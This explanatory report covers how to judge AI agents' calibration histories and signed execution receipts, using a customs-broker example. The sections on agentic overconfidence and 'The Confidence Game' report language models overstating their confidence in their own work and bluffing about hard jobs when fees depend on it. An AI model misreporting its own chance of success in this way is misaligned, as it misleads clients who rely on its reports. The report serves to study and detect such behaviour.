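Reliability measures calibration error, so despite the name, lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each group of forecasts, weighted by group size. The forecasts in both groups here are five percentage points too high, so reliability is (60 × 0.05² + 40 × 0.05²)/100 = 0.0025.

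Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from unlikely ones. The calculation is the same but uses the gap between each group's observed share and the overall 55%. This gives (60 × 0.20² + 40 × 0.30²)/100 = 0.06.

The Brier score is therefore 0.2475 + 0.0025 − 0.06 = 0.19. Scoring the 100 forecasts one by one gives the same answer. The formula is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical. Grouping similar forecasts, such as everything between 70% and 80%, usually leaves a small difference between the two results.

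An agent that says 55% before every job is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 55 of the 100 jobs succeed. Its reliability term is therefore zero. Its resolution is also zero because it gives every job the same probability. Its Brier score is 0.2475, much worse than that of the agent whose probabilities were all five points off.

The difference matters when the importer decides which files to check. If the broker rechecks the 40 jobs that the first agent put at 30%, it finds 30 of the 45 failures. The second agent's forecasts give the broker no basis for choosing among jobs, and 40 random checks would find 18 failures on average.

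Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. A reader who notices the pattern can treat the first agent's 80% as 75% and its 30% as 25%, which would have lowered its score to 0.1875. This works for future jobs only if the pattern continues, and it can't give any resolution to the agent that always forecasts 55%. Metaculus tried a similar statistical correction on AI systems' forecasts in two of its tournaments, and it improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

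Brier scores depend partly on how uncertain the outcomes are, so comparing scores from different sets of questions can mislead. If 95% of jobs succeed, an agent that always forecasts a 95% chance of success scores 0.0475, even if it can't tell which jobs are more likely to fail. To compare agents, a reader needs either a common set of questions or a benchmark forecast for each question.

### Foresight Arena

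Foresight Arena is a forecasting contest for AI agents that carries out most of these steps on the Polygon blockchain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, of the Dubai company Devnull, built it. Its questions come from Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. The agents forecast these events but don't bet on them. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions, chosen for high trading volume and current interest.

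An agent states its forecasts in hundredths of a percentage point. It hashes the round number, all the forecasts and a 32-byte salt, and submits the hash before the deadline. After the deadline it reveals the forecasts and the salt, and the contract checks them against the hash. A relay service run by the organisers pays the transaction fees, so an agent needs only a key pair to take part. The hash doesn't include the agent's address, so another agent could submit the same hash and then copy the revealed forecasts and salt, unless the contract rejects duplicate hashes.

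The contract settles each question by reading its outcome from the Gnosis Conditional Token Framework, which Polymarket also uses. The organisers can't alter this outcome, but if Polymarket settles a question wrongly, Foresight Arena will too. The contract skips questions that have no outcome yet.

Each agent gets a Brier score and what Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call an Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. The market's forecast is the Polymarket price at the deadline, taken as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If the price implies 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16, the agent's is 0.04, and the agent's Alpha Score is +0.12. An agent that copies the price gets an Alpha Score of zero. Because the agent and the market forecast the same questions, the uncertainty terms in their Brier scores cancel,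 and the agent can beat the market only through better resolution or better calibration. Prices on busy markets are usually close to calibrated, so most of any advantage must come from resolution.

Luck can easily hide such an advantage. If the market's forecast is b, the agent's is p and the true probability is q, then the variance of Alpha on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². An agent that departs further from the market has more chance to show skill, but its results are also noisier. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, that each event has a 50% chance of happening, and that the questions are independent. Under these assumptions, an evaluator needs about 0.139/α² forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage α, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

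| True advantage over the market | Forecasts needed | Rounds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

An advantage of 0.02 is large. An agent would have it if the market probability stayed at 64% and the agent's forecast at 49% when the true chance was 50%. The table also understates how many forecasts are needed when several questions are about the same election, because those questions aren't independent.

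Foresight Arena had not yet produced results about real agents when Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote their paper. They report scores for five agents named after leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and in places describe them as results of a live evaluation over 50 rounds. Under limitations, however, they state that the numbers come from a simulation and promise live results later. In the simulation, the best agent scored 0.1945, the market 0.1995 and an agent that guessed at random 0.3384. The best agent's advantage of 0.0049 wasn't statistically significant. Because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov set the simulated agents' skill themselves, the scores test their method of analysis but don't measure the real models' skill.

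Agents in the contest also register in the ERC-8004 identity registry, and after a series of rounds the contest's curator publishes their combined results in the ERC-8004 reputation registry. The commitments, forecasts and outcomes are on the blockchain, so a reader can recompute the score. A reader who sees only the registry entry has to trust the curator, as with any other rating there. The curator also submits the market prices that Alpha depends on, so a careful reader would compare these with Polymarket's own price history.

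The blockchain makes it very hard to change a forecast after committing to it, which supports Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's claim that nobody can falsify such a record. Their claim that nobody can report it selectively is too strong, because they describe no penalty for an agent that commits to a forecast and never reveals it. A reader can find unrevealed forecasts by comparing commitments with reveals, but has to know to look. The limit of one commitment per agent per round doesn't prevent selective reporting by an operator that runs many agents.

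### How AI forecasters compared with people in late 2026

On live questions, the best AI forecasters were about level with leading human forecasters by December 2026. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points, over 99 questions, in the spring 2026 tournament. In that spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

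The best bots are not typical, however. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so running on a language model isn't enough to show that an unknown agent forecasts as well as the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An AI took first place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

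ForecastBench, another live benchmark, shows a similar result, but its evidence on human forecasters is weaker. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to adjust statistically because the humans and the AI systems had answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

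Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters may see the crowd's probability (the "price") before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the price available to them and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 had done significantly worse than the price and none significantly better. On a scale where answering 50% every time earns 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. Anyone can copy a public price, so a calibration history on such questions should record the price at the time of each forecast.

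## Judging a calibration history: sample size, selection and strategic confidence

If the customs agent's operator has published every commitment, forecast, outcome and score, the importer can see that the forecasts came before the outcomes. It still has to rule out luck, easy questions, and the possibility that the operator ran many agents and is showing only the best. It also has to consider whether an agent that forecasts honestly in a contest will do so when a high forecast wins it a job.

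### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the share of correct forecasts among n independent ones would have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/n). After 20 forecasts this is 6.7 percentage points, so the expected ten-point gap is about 1.5 standard deviations. After 50 forecasts it is 4.2 points, and the gap is about 2.4 standard deviations.

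A gap of 1.5 standard deviations is weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated agent would get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time. The overconfident agent can also appear calibrated by chance. The table shows how often a reader would detect its overconfidence with a test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of calibrated agents.

| Forecasts at 90% | Expected gap in standard deviations | Reject the agent if it gets at least | Chance of catching the overconfident agent |
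|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 5 wrong | 37% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 10 wrong | 56% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 16 wrong | 87% |

Only forecasts of about 90% count here. An agent with 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten probabilities has just 20 at each, and a reader who tests all ten separately has about a 40% chance of finding fault with a calibrated agent. Adding up the whole record first avoids this. The agent that put 60 jobs at 80% and 40 jobs at 30% in effect forecast 60 acceptances. It got 55, only 1.2 standard deviations fewer, so its five-point error could easily be chance. However, the total can hide errors in opposite directions.

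Forecasts on related questions carry less information than the same number of independent forecasts. If forecasts come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, then n forecasts are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the 50 files come from ten suppliers, five from each, and a supplier's vague product descriptions tend to spoil all five of its files. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 forecasts are worth about 17 independent ones. For questions that share a theme, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend calculating the margin of error from whole groups instead of single questions.

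### Easy questions, and calibration without knowledge

Even a long record can overstate an agent's skill if the questions were easy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that the market's Brier score was 0.167 on sports and 0.234 on geopolitics. An agent that copied the market price would therefore look much better on sports than on geopolitics, although its Alpha Score would be zero on both.

No market sets a price on whether a broker will accept a file of customs codes, so the importer can give two agents the same files or compare each forecast with the past acceptance rate for that kind of product. If an agent's forecasts are no more accurate than the past rate, they give the importer no new information.

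Calibration by itself doesn't show knowledge of the subject. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) for a forecaster that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and learns each outcome before the next forecast. The outcomes can follow any pattern, even one an adversary chooses to make the forecaster look bad. The adversary can defeat any fixed rule by preventing the event whenever the forecast is 50% or more and letting it happen otherwise, as *U-Calibration* (2023) points out. But a forecaster that chooses partly at random will almost surely become calibrated in the long run, according to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008). This holds even if the adversary knows the method, as long as it doesn't know the result of the current random draw.

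*Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes a later method of Foster's that chooses at random between two neighbouring probabilities. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and so far events it put at 40% have happened too often and events it put at 50% too rarely. It picks one of these two probabilities at random. If the event happens, a forecast of 40% increases the error in the 40% group, while a forecast of 50% reduces the error in the 50% group. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the adversary does. Such a pair always exists unless some probability has no error, because events put at 0% can't happen too rarely and events put at 100% can't happen too often.

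A small reliability term in Murphy's split of the Brier score is therefore not evidence of skill, but the theorem doesn't mean that an ignorant agent can get a good Brier score. When reliability is close to zero, the score is roughly uncertainty minus resolution, and resolution can't be negative. The method therefore guarantees a long-run score about as good as always stating the overall success rate, but doesn't guarantee a better one. In the earlier example of 100 customs jobs, that score is 0.2475, against 0.19 for the agent that could partly tell good files from bad ones, so knowledge still improves a proper score.

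The method also needs time and prompt feedback. Its calibration error above a small fixed tolerance shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting this excess to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts. An agent that must commit to 100 forecasts at once can't use the method, because it gets no feedback between them.

### One thousand guessers

An operator can also produce an impressive record by running many agents. Suppose 1,000 identities each guess the same ten coin flips at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1,023/1,024)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 62%. An operator who controls all the identities can raise this to 1,000/1,024, or about 98%, by giving each one a different sequence of guesses. With 1,024 identities, a perfect record is certain.

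The same method works in Foresight Arena. It limits each identity to one commitment per round, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count as protection against Sybil identities, but an operator with many identities can still make many commitments. With seven yes-or-no questions in a round, 128 identities can cover every combination of answers, so one of them will get a perfect score.

Over 50 rounds an operator can no longer cover every combination, but luck can still produce a convincing record. Suppose all 350 questions are independent and the market correctly puts each at 50%. An operator runs 1,000 agents with no forecasting skill, and each moves every market price up or down by three points at random. The best of them would typically beat the market by about 0.004 per question, or 2.7 standard errors. A buyer who saw only that agent would calculate that luck produces such a result about once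 in 270 tries.

The claim that nobody can selectively report a Foresight Arena record therefore holds, at best, for a single identity. An operator can't delete an identity's bad forecasts, but it can abandon that identity and advertise another.

Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a major leaderboard for language models. It shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the organisers had an undisclosed policy that let a few companies test several private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4.

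If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the variant's true level. Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly sensible product testing, but its published score is still too high on average because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of them work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard. They recommend that the organisers permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

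To correct statistically for selection, a reader needs to know how many attempts were made. With 1,000 attempts, the reader should demand a result that a single unskilled agent would achieve less than once in 20,000 tries, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. An operator that hides its other identities also hides the number of attempts. A fresh test doesn't depend on that number, because the importer chooses one agent and then counts only the forecasts it makes afterwards. In such a test, the lucky coin guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating its perfect record.

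### What agents expect of their own work

The importer cares most about forecasts of the agent's own success, and the evidence on these is discouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished change. The second agent could read the code but not run it. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

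The table also shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
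| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With gaps this large, 100 tasks are enough to show overconfidence. In all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures better than those made afterwards, but 100 tasks are too few to establish that difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the second agent's confidence. In one case its estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it saw the code, which was wrong. Asking several models for a second opinion didn't help much either. Before the work, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

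Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated probability and observed success across groups of similar forecasts. It fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so they were no better at telling good from bad. A simple statistical adjustment of its ordinary estimates cut its calibration error to 0.01 but couldn't improve how they ranked the solutions.

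These were programming tasks, and newer models have replaced all three, so the importer shouldn't assume the same gap for its customs agent. But it should check the agent's stated confidence against results before relying on that confidence.

### Fitting and training better forecasts

A separate model that predicts success from the way the agent worked can improve forecasts. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of a run from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. The features included how steady the probabilities were within a step and how they changed between the first step and the last. They then used a simple logistic regression to turn the features into a probability of success.

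On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, the agent's own stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.656, and the fitted model's was 0.031. The fitted model was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.644), so it mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeded. AUROC rose more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.593 to 0.706. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. The 0.031 calibration error is smaller than this 5–10% disagreement rate, so its last decimal places don't mean much. The method also needs the word probabilities, which an operator that rents its model may not get and an outside client usually can't see.

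Another approach is to train the agent itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that it would eventually complete the task. During training, it attempted each task six times and received a reward for each statement based on the statement's Brier score against the final result.

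Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always predicted a 5.7% chance of success would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning this rate.

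Some of it was real discrimination. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that ended in success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The trained agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A customs agent with this skill could usefully turn down difficult shipments, but it couldn't tell the importer which of two files for the same shipment to use.

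### The Confidence Game

The agents in these experiments gained nothing by overstating their confidence, but working agents usually benefit from it because confident agents get hired. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models what happens when agents have this incentive.

Each agent has a hidden ability, high or low, and is secretly either honest or strategic. A high-ability agent finds more of its jobs easy. Before each job, the agent learns whether the job is easy or hard for it, which determines its chance of success, and then reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees over two rounds, and it earns the fee even if it fails.

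After each report, the user decides whether to hire the agent or do the job herself, which always works but costs more. Suppose a correct file is worth $100 to an importer, its broker would charge $50, and the agent charges $20. Hiring the agent saves $30 but risks losing the $100 value of the file, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1 − 30/100, or 70%. The model assumes that the agent's chance of success is above this threshold for easy jobs and below it for hard ones. The user sees how a job turned out only if she hired the agent for it.

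Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium when its report affects its income. If the importer believed every report, it would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report. A strategic agent could then earn a fee by bluffing without hurting its reputation, so it would bluff.

How often agents bluff depends on what they would lose by failing. If an importer hires only agents that report high confidence, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard job. If one failure would lose it the next job, a bluff wins today's fee but puts the next one at risk. When hard jobs fail 70% of the time, such an agent still bluffs on all of them if it values today's fee at more than 70% of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard jobs. It never stops completely, because the importer would then forgive failures again,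 which would make bluffing safe.

The patient agent bluffs more often as its reputation for honesty and ability improves, because an importer who trusts it is readier to blame a failure on bad luck. Strategic agents can also understate their confidence, but only if the user believes that fewer than half of all agents are honest, in which case a low report can be a better sign than a high one.

Outcomes give the importer limited information. A single failure after a high report could mean that the agent bluffed or was unlucky, and if the importer withholds a job, it sees no outcome. A report can also move the importer's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability in opposite directions. If every strategic agent bluffs, a low report proves that the agent is honest, but it also suggests lower ability, since able agents find fewer jobs hard.

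Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position, with 100 combinations of reputation and patience. They gave the model the true chance of success, so it didn't have to estimate this itself. It reported high confidence on 56% of hard jobs and 98% of easy ones. In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and had to estimate its own chance of success. Its reported confidence was too high by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for it, and by 19.2 points in the game. Among answers given 90% confidence or more, accuracy was 87% when the researchers simply asked and 74% in the game.

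In calculations based on the first experiment, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Even a sceptical user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would suffer 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer distinguish easy jobs from hard ones. The calculations modelled users as mathematical formulas, and real clients might react differently.

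Arghal and colleagues don't propose a specific remedy. In their model, the agent earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails, and nobody scores its reports, so changing either condition might help.

### When a forecast earns both a score and a job

Paying an agent for accuracy with a proper score makes honesty its best policy only if it gains nothing else from its forecast. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent whose report determines both its accuracy payment and whether it gets approval to act. They show that the client can still choose the right agents, provided it sets a higher approval threshold than it would for honest ones.

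Suppose winning the customs job is worth $20 to the agent, and the importer also pays an accuracy bonus of $500 minus $500 times the Brier score. An agent that believes its chance of success is p but reports r loses (r − p)² × $500 of its expected bonus. The importer wants only agents with at least a 70% chance. If it accepts any agent that reports 70% or more, an agent that believes its chance is 55% will exaggerate, because reporting 70% costs it only $11.25 in expected bonus and wins it a job worth $20.

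The importer should set the bar, r, where an agent at exactly 70% would break even by exaggerating. Solving (r − 0.7)² × $500 = $20 gives a bar of 90%.

| Agent's true belief | Cost of claiming 90% | Best report | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $45 | 60% | No |
| 65% | $31.25 | 65% | No |
| 70% | $20 | 90% | Yes, though it gains nothing by it |
| 80% | $5 | 90% | Yes |
| 95% | None, as it is already above the bar | 95% | Yes |

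The importer hires exactly the agents it wants, but their reports are no longer honest. Every agent whose honest forecast would be between 70% and 90% claims 90%, so a calibration history from this market would show overconfidence. A reader of such a history needs to know what decisions depended on the forecasts.

This solution requires the importer to know how much the job is worth to the agent compared with the bonus. The bonus must also be large. With a Brier score and these figures, no bar works if the $500 bonus falls below about $222, because some agents under 70% would then gain by claiming 100%. The logarithmic score has no such limit, since a wrong claim of 100% carries an infinite penalty, but the bar may have to be very close to 100%. Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that the agent gets a score whether or not it wins approval, but a customs agent that doesn't get the job produces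 no file to score unless the importer pays for some rejected jobs as tests.

### From one field to another

The importer may want to use an agent's calibration history on toys to judge its forecasts about chemicals. The best available evidence on whether this works comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fitted their statistical model on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another. They tested a fitted model rather than an agent's own stated confidence, but with either, calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

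| Fitted on | Applied to | Calibration error | Calibration error if fitted on the new set | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning questions) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
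| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Calibration carried over well between similar kinds of question but badly to much harder ones, even when the subject matter was similar. Zhang and colleagues classed MMLU-Pro and HLE together as reasoning tasks, yet a calibration model fitted on MMLU-Pro gave probabilities for HLE that were wrong by 50 percentage points on average. They attribute this to differences in how the agent reasons on the two sets. But the model ranked the HLE answers as well as one fitted on HLE itself, so much of the error probably came from its probabilities being too high throughout.

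Fitting on a wider range of tasks slightly improved calibration. A version that Zhang and colleagues fitted on seven sets of questions had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that it had not seen, compared with 0.142 for a version fitted on GAIA directly. However, its ranking was worse.

For chemicals, the importer could start by using the agent's forecasts only to decide which files the broker should check first. To learn how often the agent's 90% forecasts are correct for chemicals, the importer needs results from chemical shipments, with at least 50 to 100 forecasts at 90% if it wants to detect a ten-point error.

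## Signing a record of a run: what it contains and who should sign

The importer can learn from a calibration history how far to trust the customs agent's forecasts, but not how the agent does its work. The agent may have looked up every product in a tariff database, or it may have guessed from the product names and been lucky. Its operator can show which happened with an execution attestation, which is a signed or mathematically proven statement that a particular run took place in a particular way. The simplest kind is a receipt, a signed note that records one call's time and hashes of its input and output.

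### One paid call, field by field

Suppose the customs agent pays a tariff database five cents to look up the code for a ceramic knife. A receipt for this call needs at least seven fields.

| Field | In this example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The customs agent's public key | The operator can credit the lookup to any of its agents |
| Action | "Tariff lookup" | A reader can't tell a lookup from a cancelled order |
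| Input hash | Hash of the product description | The agent can claim that it asked about a different product |
| Output hash | Hash of the code that came back | The agent can blame the database for a code it made up |
| Status | Success, error or refusal | Failed and refused calls pass for finished work |
| Time | 14:05 UTC on 3 March | A reader can't tell which version of the agent made the call, or whether the signer's key was still valid |
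| Signer's key | An identifier for the database's public key | A reader doesn't know which key to use to check the signature |

For a paid call, the signer should add the price and a payment reference. Without them, a reader can't match the receipt to a payment. Escrow deposits for rated jobs on Base have the same problem.

Hashes keep receipts short and keep the importer's product list out of them. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so the signer should add a random salt before hashing it, as with forecasts.

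The signer and the reader must also write the data in exactly the same way. The records "product: knife, quantity: 1" and "quantity: 1, product: knife" mean the same thing but have different hashes. Receipt formats therefore specify a canonical form, for instance with field names in alphabetical order and no spaces between fields.

### Checking a receipt

The operator gives the importer the receipt, the product description, the returned code and any salts. The importer's agent then takes five steps.

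1. Get the signer's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as the database's own website.
2. Put the signed fields into canonical form.
3. Use the public key to check the signature against them.
4. Hash the description and the code, and compare the results with the hashes in the receipt.
5. Check that the key was valid at the stated time, and that the agent, action and status match the operator's claims.

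The first step matters because a forger can generate a key pair, sign a receipt in the database's name and enclose the matching public key. A reader who checked the signature with that key would find it valid. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, forbids readers from relying on a key enclosed in a receipt, and considers a signature checked that way worse than no signature because it gives false assurance.

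The second step can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Farley found that some programs using his format signed only the receipt's contents, while others signed the whole receipt except the signature. A reader that applies the wrong rule rejects a genuine receipt, so the August 2026 version of the draft defines both rules.

### True signatures on false statements

If the database signs a receipt for a lookup that never happened, the receipt still passes all five checks, because a signature shows only who made a statement. Whether the statement is true depends on what the signer observed and whether it had a reason to lie.

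Readers can also misunderstand an accurate receipt. Farley's format is mainly for gateways, programs that sit between an agent and its tools and check each request against the operator's rules. In one example from the draft, a gateway refuses an agent's request to delete a database because the agent's trust level is too low. When a gateway allows a request, its receipt proves only that it gave permission. Proving that the tool ran takes a second receipt, issued after the call. If that second receipt is missing, the gateway may still have allowed the call.

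A receipt can cite outside support, such as a data owner's confirmation that the agent had the right to use certain data. But the signer also writes this part and can name any authority. Farley lets readers count the support as independent only if the authority signed the claim itself, the signature is valid, and the reader got the authority's key from another source. The reader also needs reason to believe that the receipt's signer doesn't control that key, since an operator could otherwise create a second key and confirm its own statements. Even genuine support may have little to do with the decision, because the authority's claim doesn't refer to the particular request, so the signer can attach it to many receipts.

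### What each possible signer saw

| Signer | What it saw | What it could gain by lying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Everything it sent and received | A better record, or cover for an attacker who has taken it over |
| The operator's gateway | Every call that passed through it | A better record for the operator |
| The marketplace | The order, payment and delivered file, if they pass through it | More commission, if buyers trust its sellers |
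| The service that received the call | The request and its own reply | Cover for its own mistakes, or the goodwill of a regular customer |
| The paying client | The order, the delivered file and, later, whether the broker accepted it | A refund or harm to a rival, or a better record if the client is really the operator |

The agent has the fullest view of the run, but its receipts are the least reliable, since an attacker who controls the agent also controls what it signs. These receipts can still expose honest mistakes. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design by Abhinaba Basu in which the software that runs a language model signs receipts for the model's tool calls, to catch the model inventing results.

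A separate gateway is harder for a hijacked agent to corrupt. This helps an operator supervise its own agent, but a stranger still has to trust the operator. Farley's software and a product called Pipelock both work this way. According to Figuera, Pipelock's makers consider signing inside the agent the weakest arrangement and planned an independent signer, but had not released one by May 2026.

Marketplaces observe more when they run the work themselves. In one of Farley's receipt types, a neutral platform runs a contest between two agents and signs the result.

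The tariff database can sign a reliable record of the lookup because it handled the request and its operator usually gains little from the agent's reputation. But receipts for 200 lookups would show that the agent looked up 200 products, not whether it put the right codes in the file. The importer can sign for the file it received, but may refuse while it argues for a refund.

For the customs job, each party should sign only what it saw. The database would sign for the lookups, the marketplace for the order, payment and delivery time, and the importer for the hash of the delivered file. To invent a job, the operator would then need several signers to sign matching false records. This offers no extra protection if the operator secretly controls all of them.

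Some proposals already combine evidence from several parties. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) links receipt fields to legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act. The May version added a field intended to prove that two agents saw the same data even if an attacker controlled the intermediary between them.

*Execution receipts for AI agents*, a proposal on Ethereum's discussion forum, covers whole sessions instead of single calls. A session receipt could include the task, the agent's permissions, the files it changed and a summary of its commands. The details would stay private, and only a hash would go on the blockchain. The proposal leaves open whether agents, users, validators or a shared registry should publish the hash. Publishing it shows only that the receipt existed by that date and hasn't changed since, so who signs the receipt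 matters more than who publishes the hash.

None of these proposals is a standard. Farley's and Gomes Marques's documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire within six months. The IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Its tracker listed the June version of Farley's draft as an individual submission with no publication stream, so the draft had no IETF endorsement. The August version of Farley's draft expires on 2 March 2027, and Gomes Marques's draft expires on 4 March. Both authors want "Informational" status, so their formats would not become internet standards even if the drafts reached final publication.

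Farley lists eleven implementations, but they are weak evidence of wide support. Eight come from Farley's company, ScopeBlind, or its Veritas Acta project, and the other three, associated with Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, don't produce receipts themselves.

### Notarized Agents and its protocol, Sello

Figuera, an independent researcher, proposes that the service receiving a call should always be the one to sign. The design distinguishes an agent's owner, on whose behalf it acts, from the operator that runs it. Suppose a small customs firm owns the customs agent but a hosting company runs it. The firm wants to know what the agent did without trusting the agent or the host.

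The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that services check before they accept its requests. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the token also contains the firm's public encryption key and a list of logs.

1. The agent calls the tariff database and presents its token. The database checks the signature of the token's issuer.
2. The database carries out the lookup or refuses it.
3. The database writes a receipt with an agent identifier derived from the token, the action, the two hashes, the status and the time.
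4. It encrypts the receipt with the firm's public key, so that only the firm can read it.
5. It adds a hash of the token and the log's address, and signs the whole with its own key.
6. It sends the signed receipt to a public transparency log, which returns proof of the entry.

To reconstruct what the agent did, the firm hashes the token and searches each log for entries with that hash. For every entry, it checks the log's address and proof, looks up the database's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt. The agent and the host can't forge these receipts because they don't have the database's signing key.

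The token contains the encryption key because the database has no other reliable way to learn whose key to use. If the agent supplied the key, a hijacked agent could give the attacker's key, and the firm couldn't read the receipts. Changing the key inside the token breaks the issuer's signature. This protection depends on the issuer, which Figuera omits from the list of parties whose keys must stay safe. A host that could issue tokens could insert its own key.

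Despite the encryption, anyone reading the log can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, so a rival could count how often an agent used a service.

### Cost and adoption

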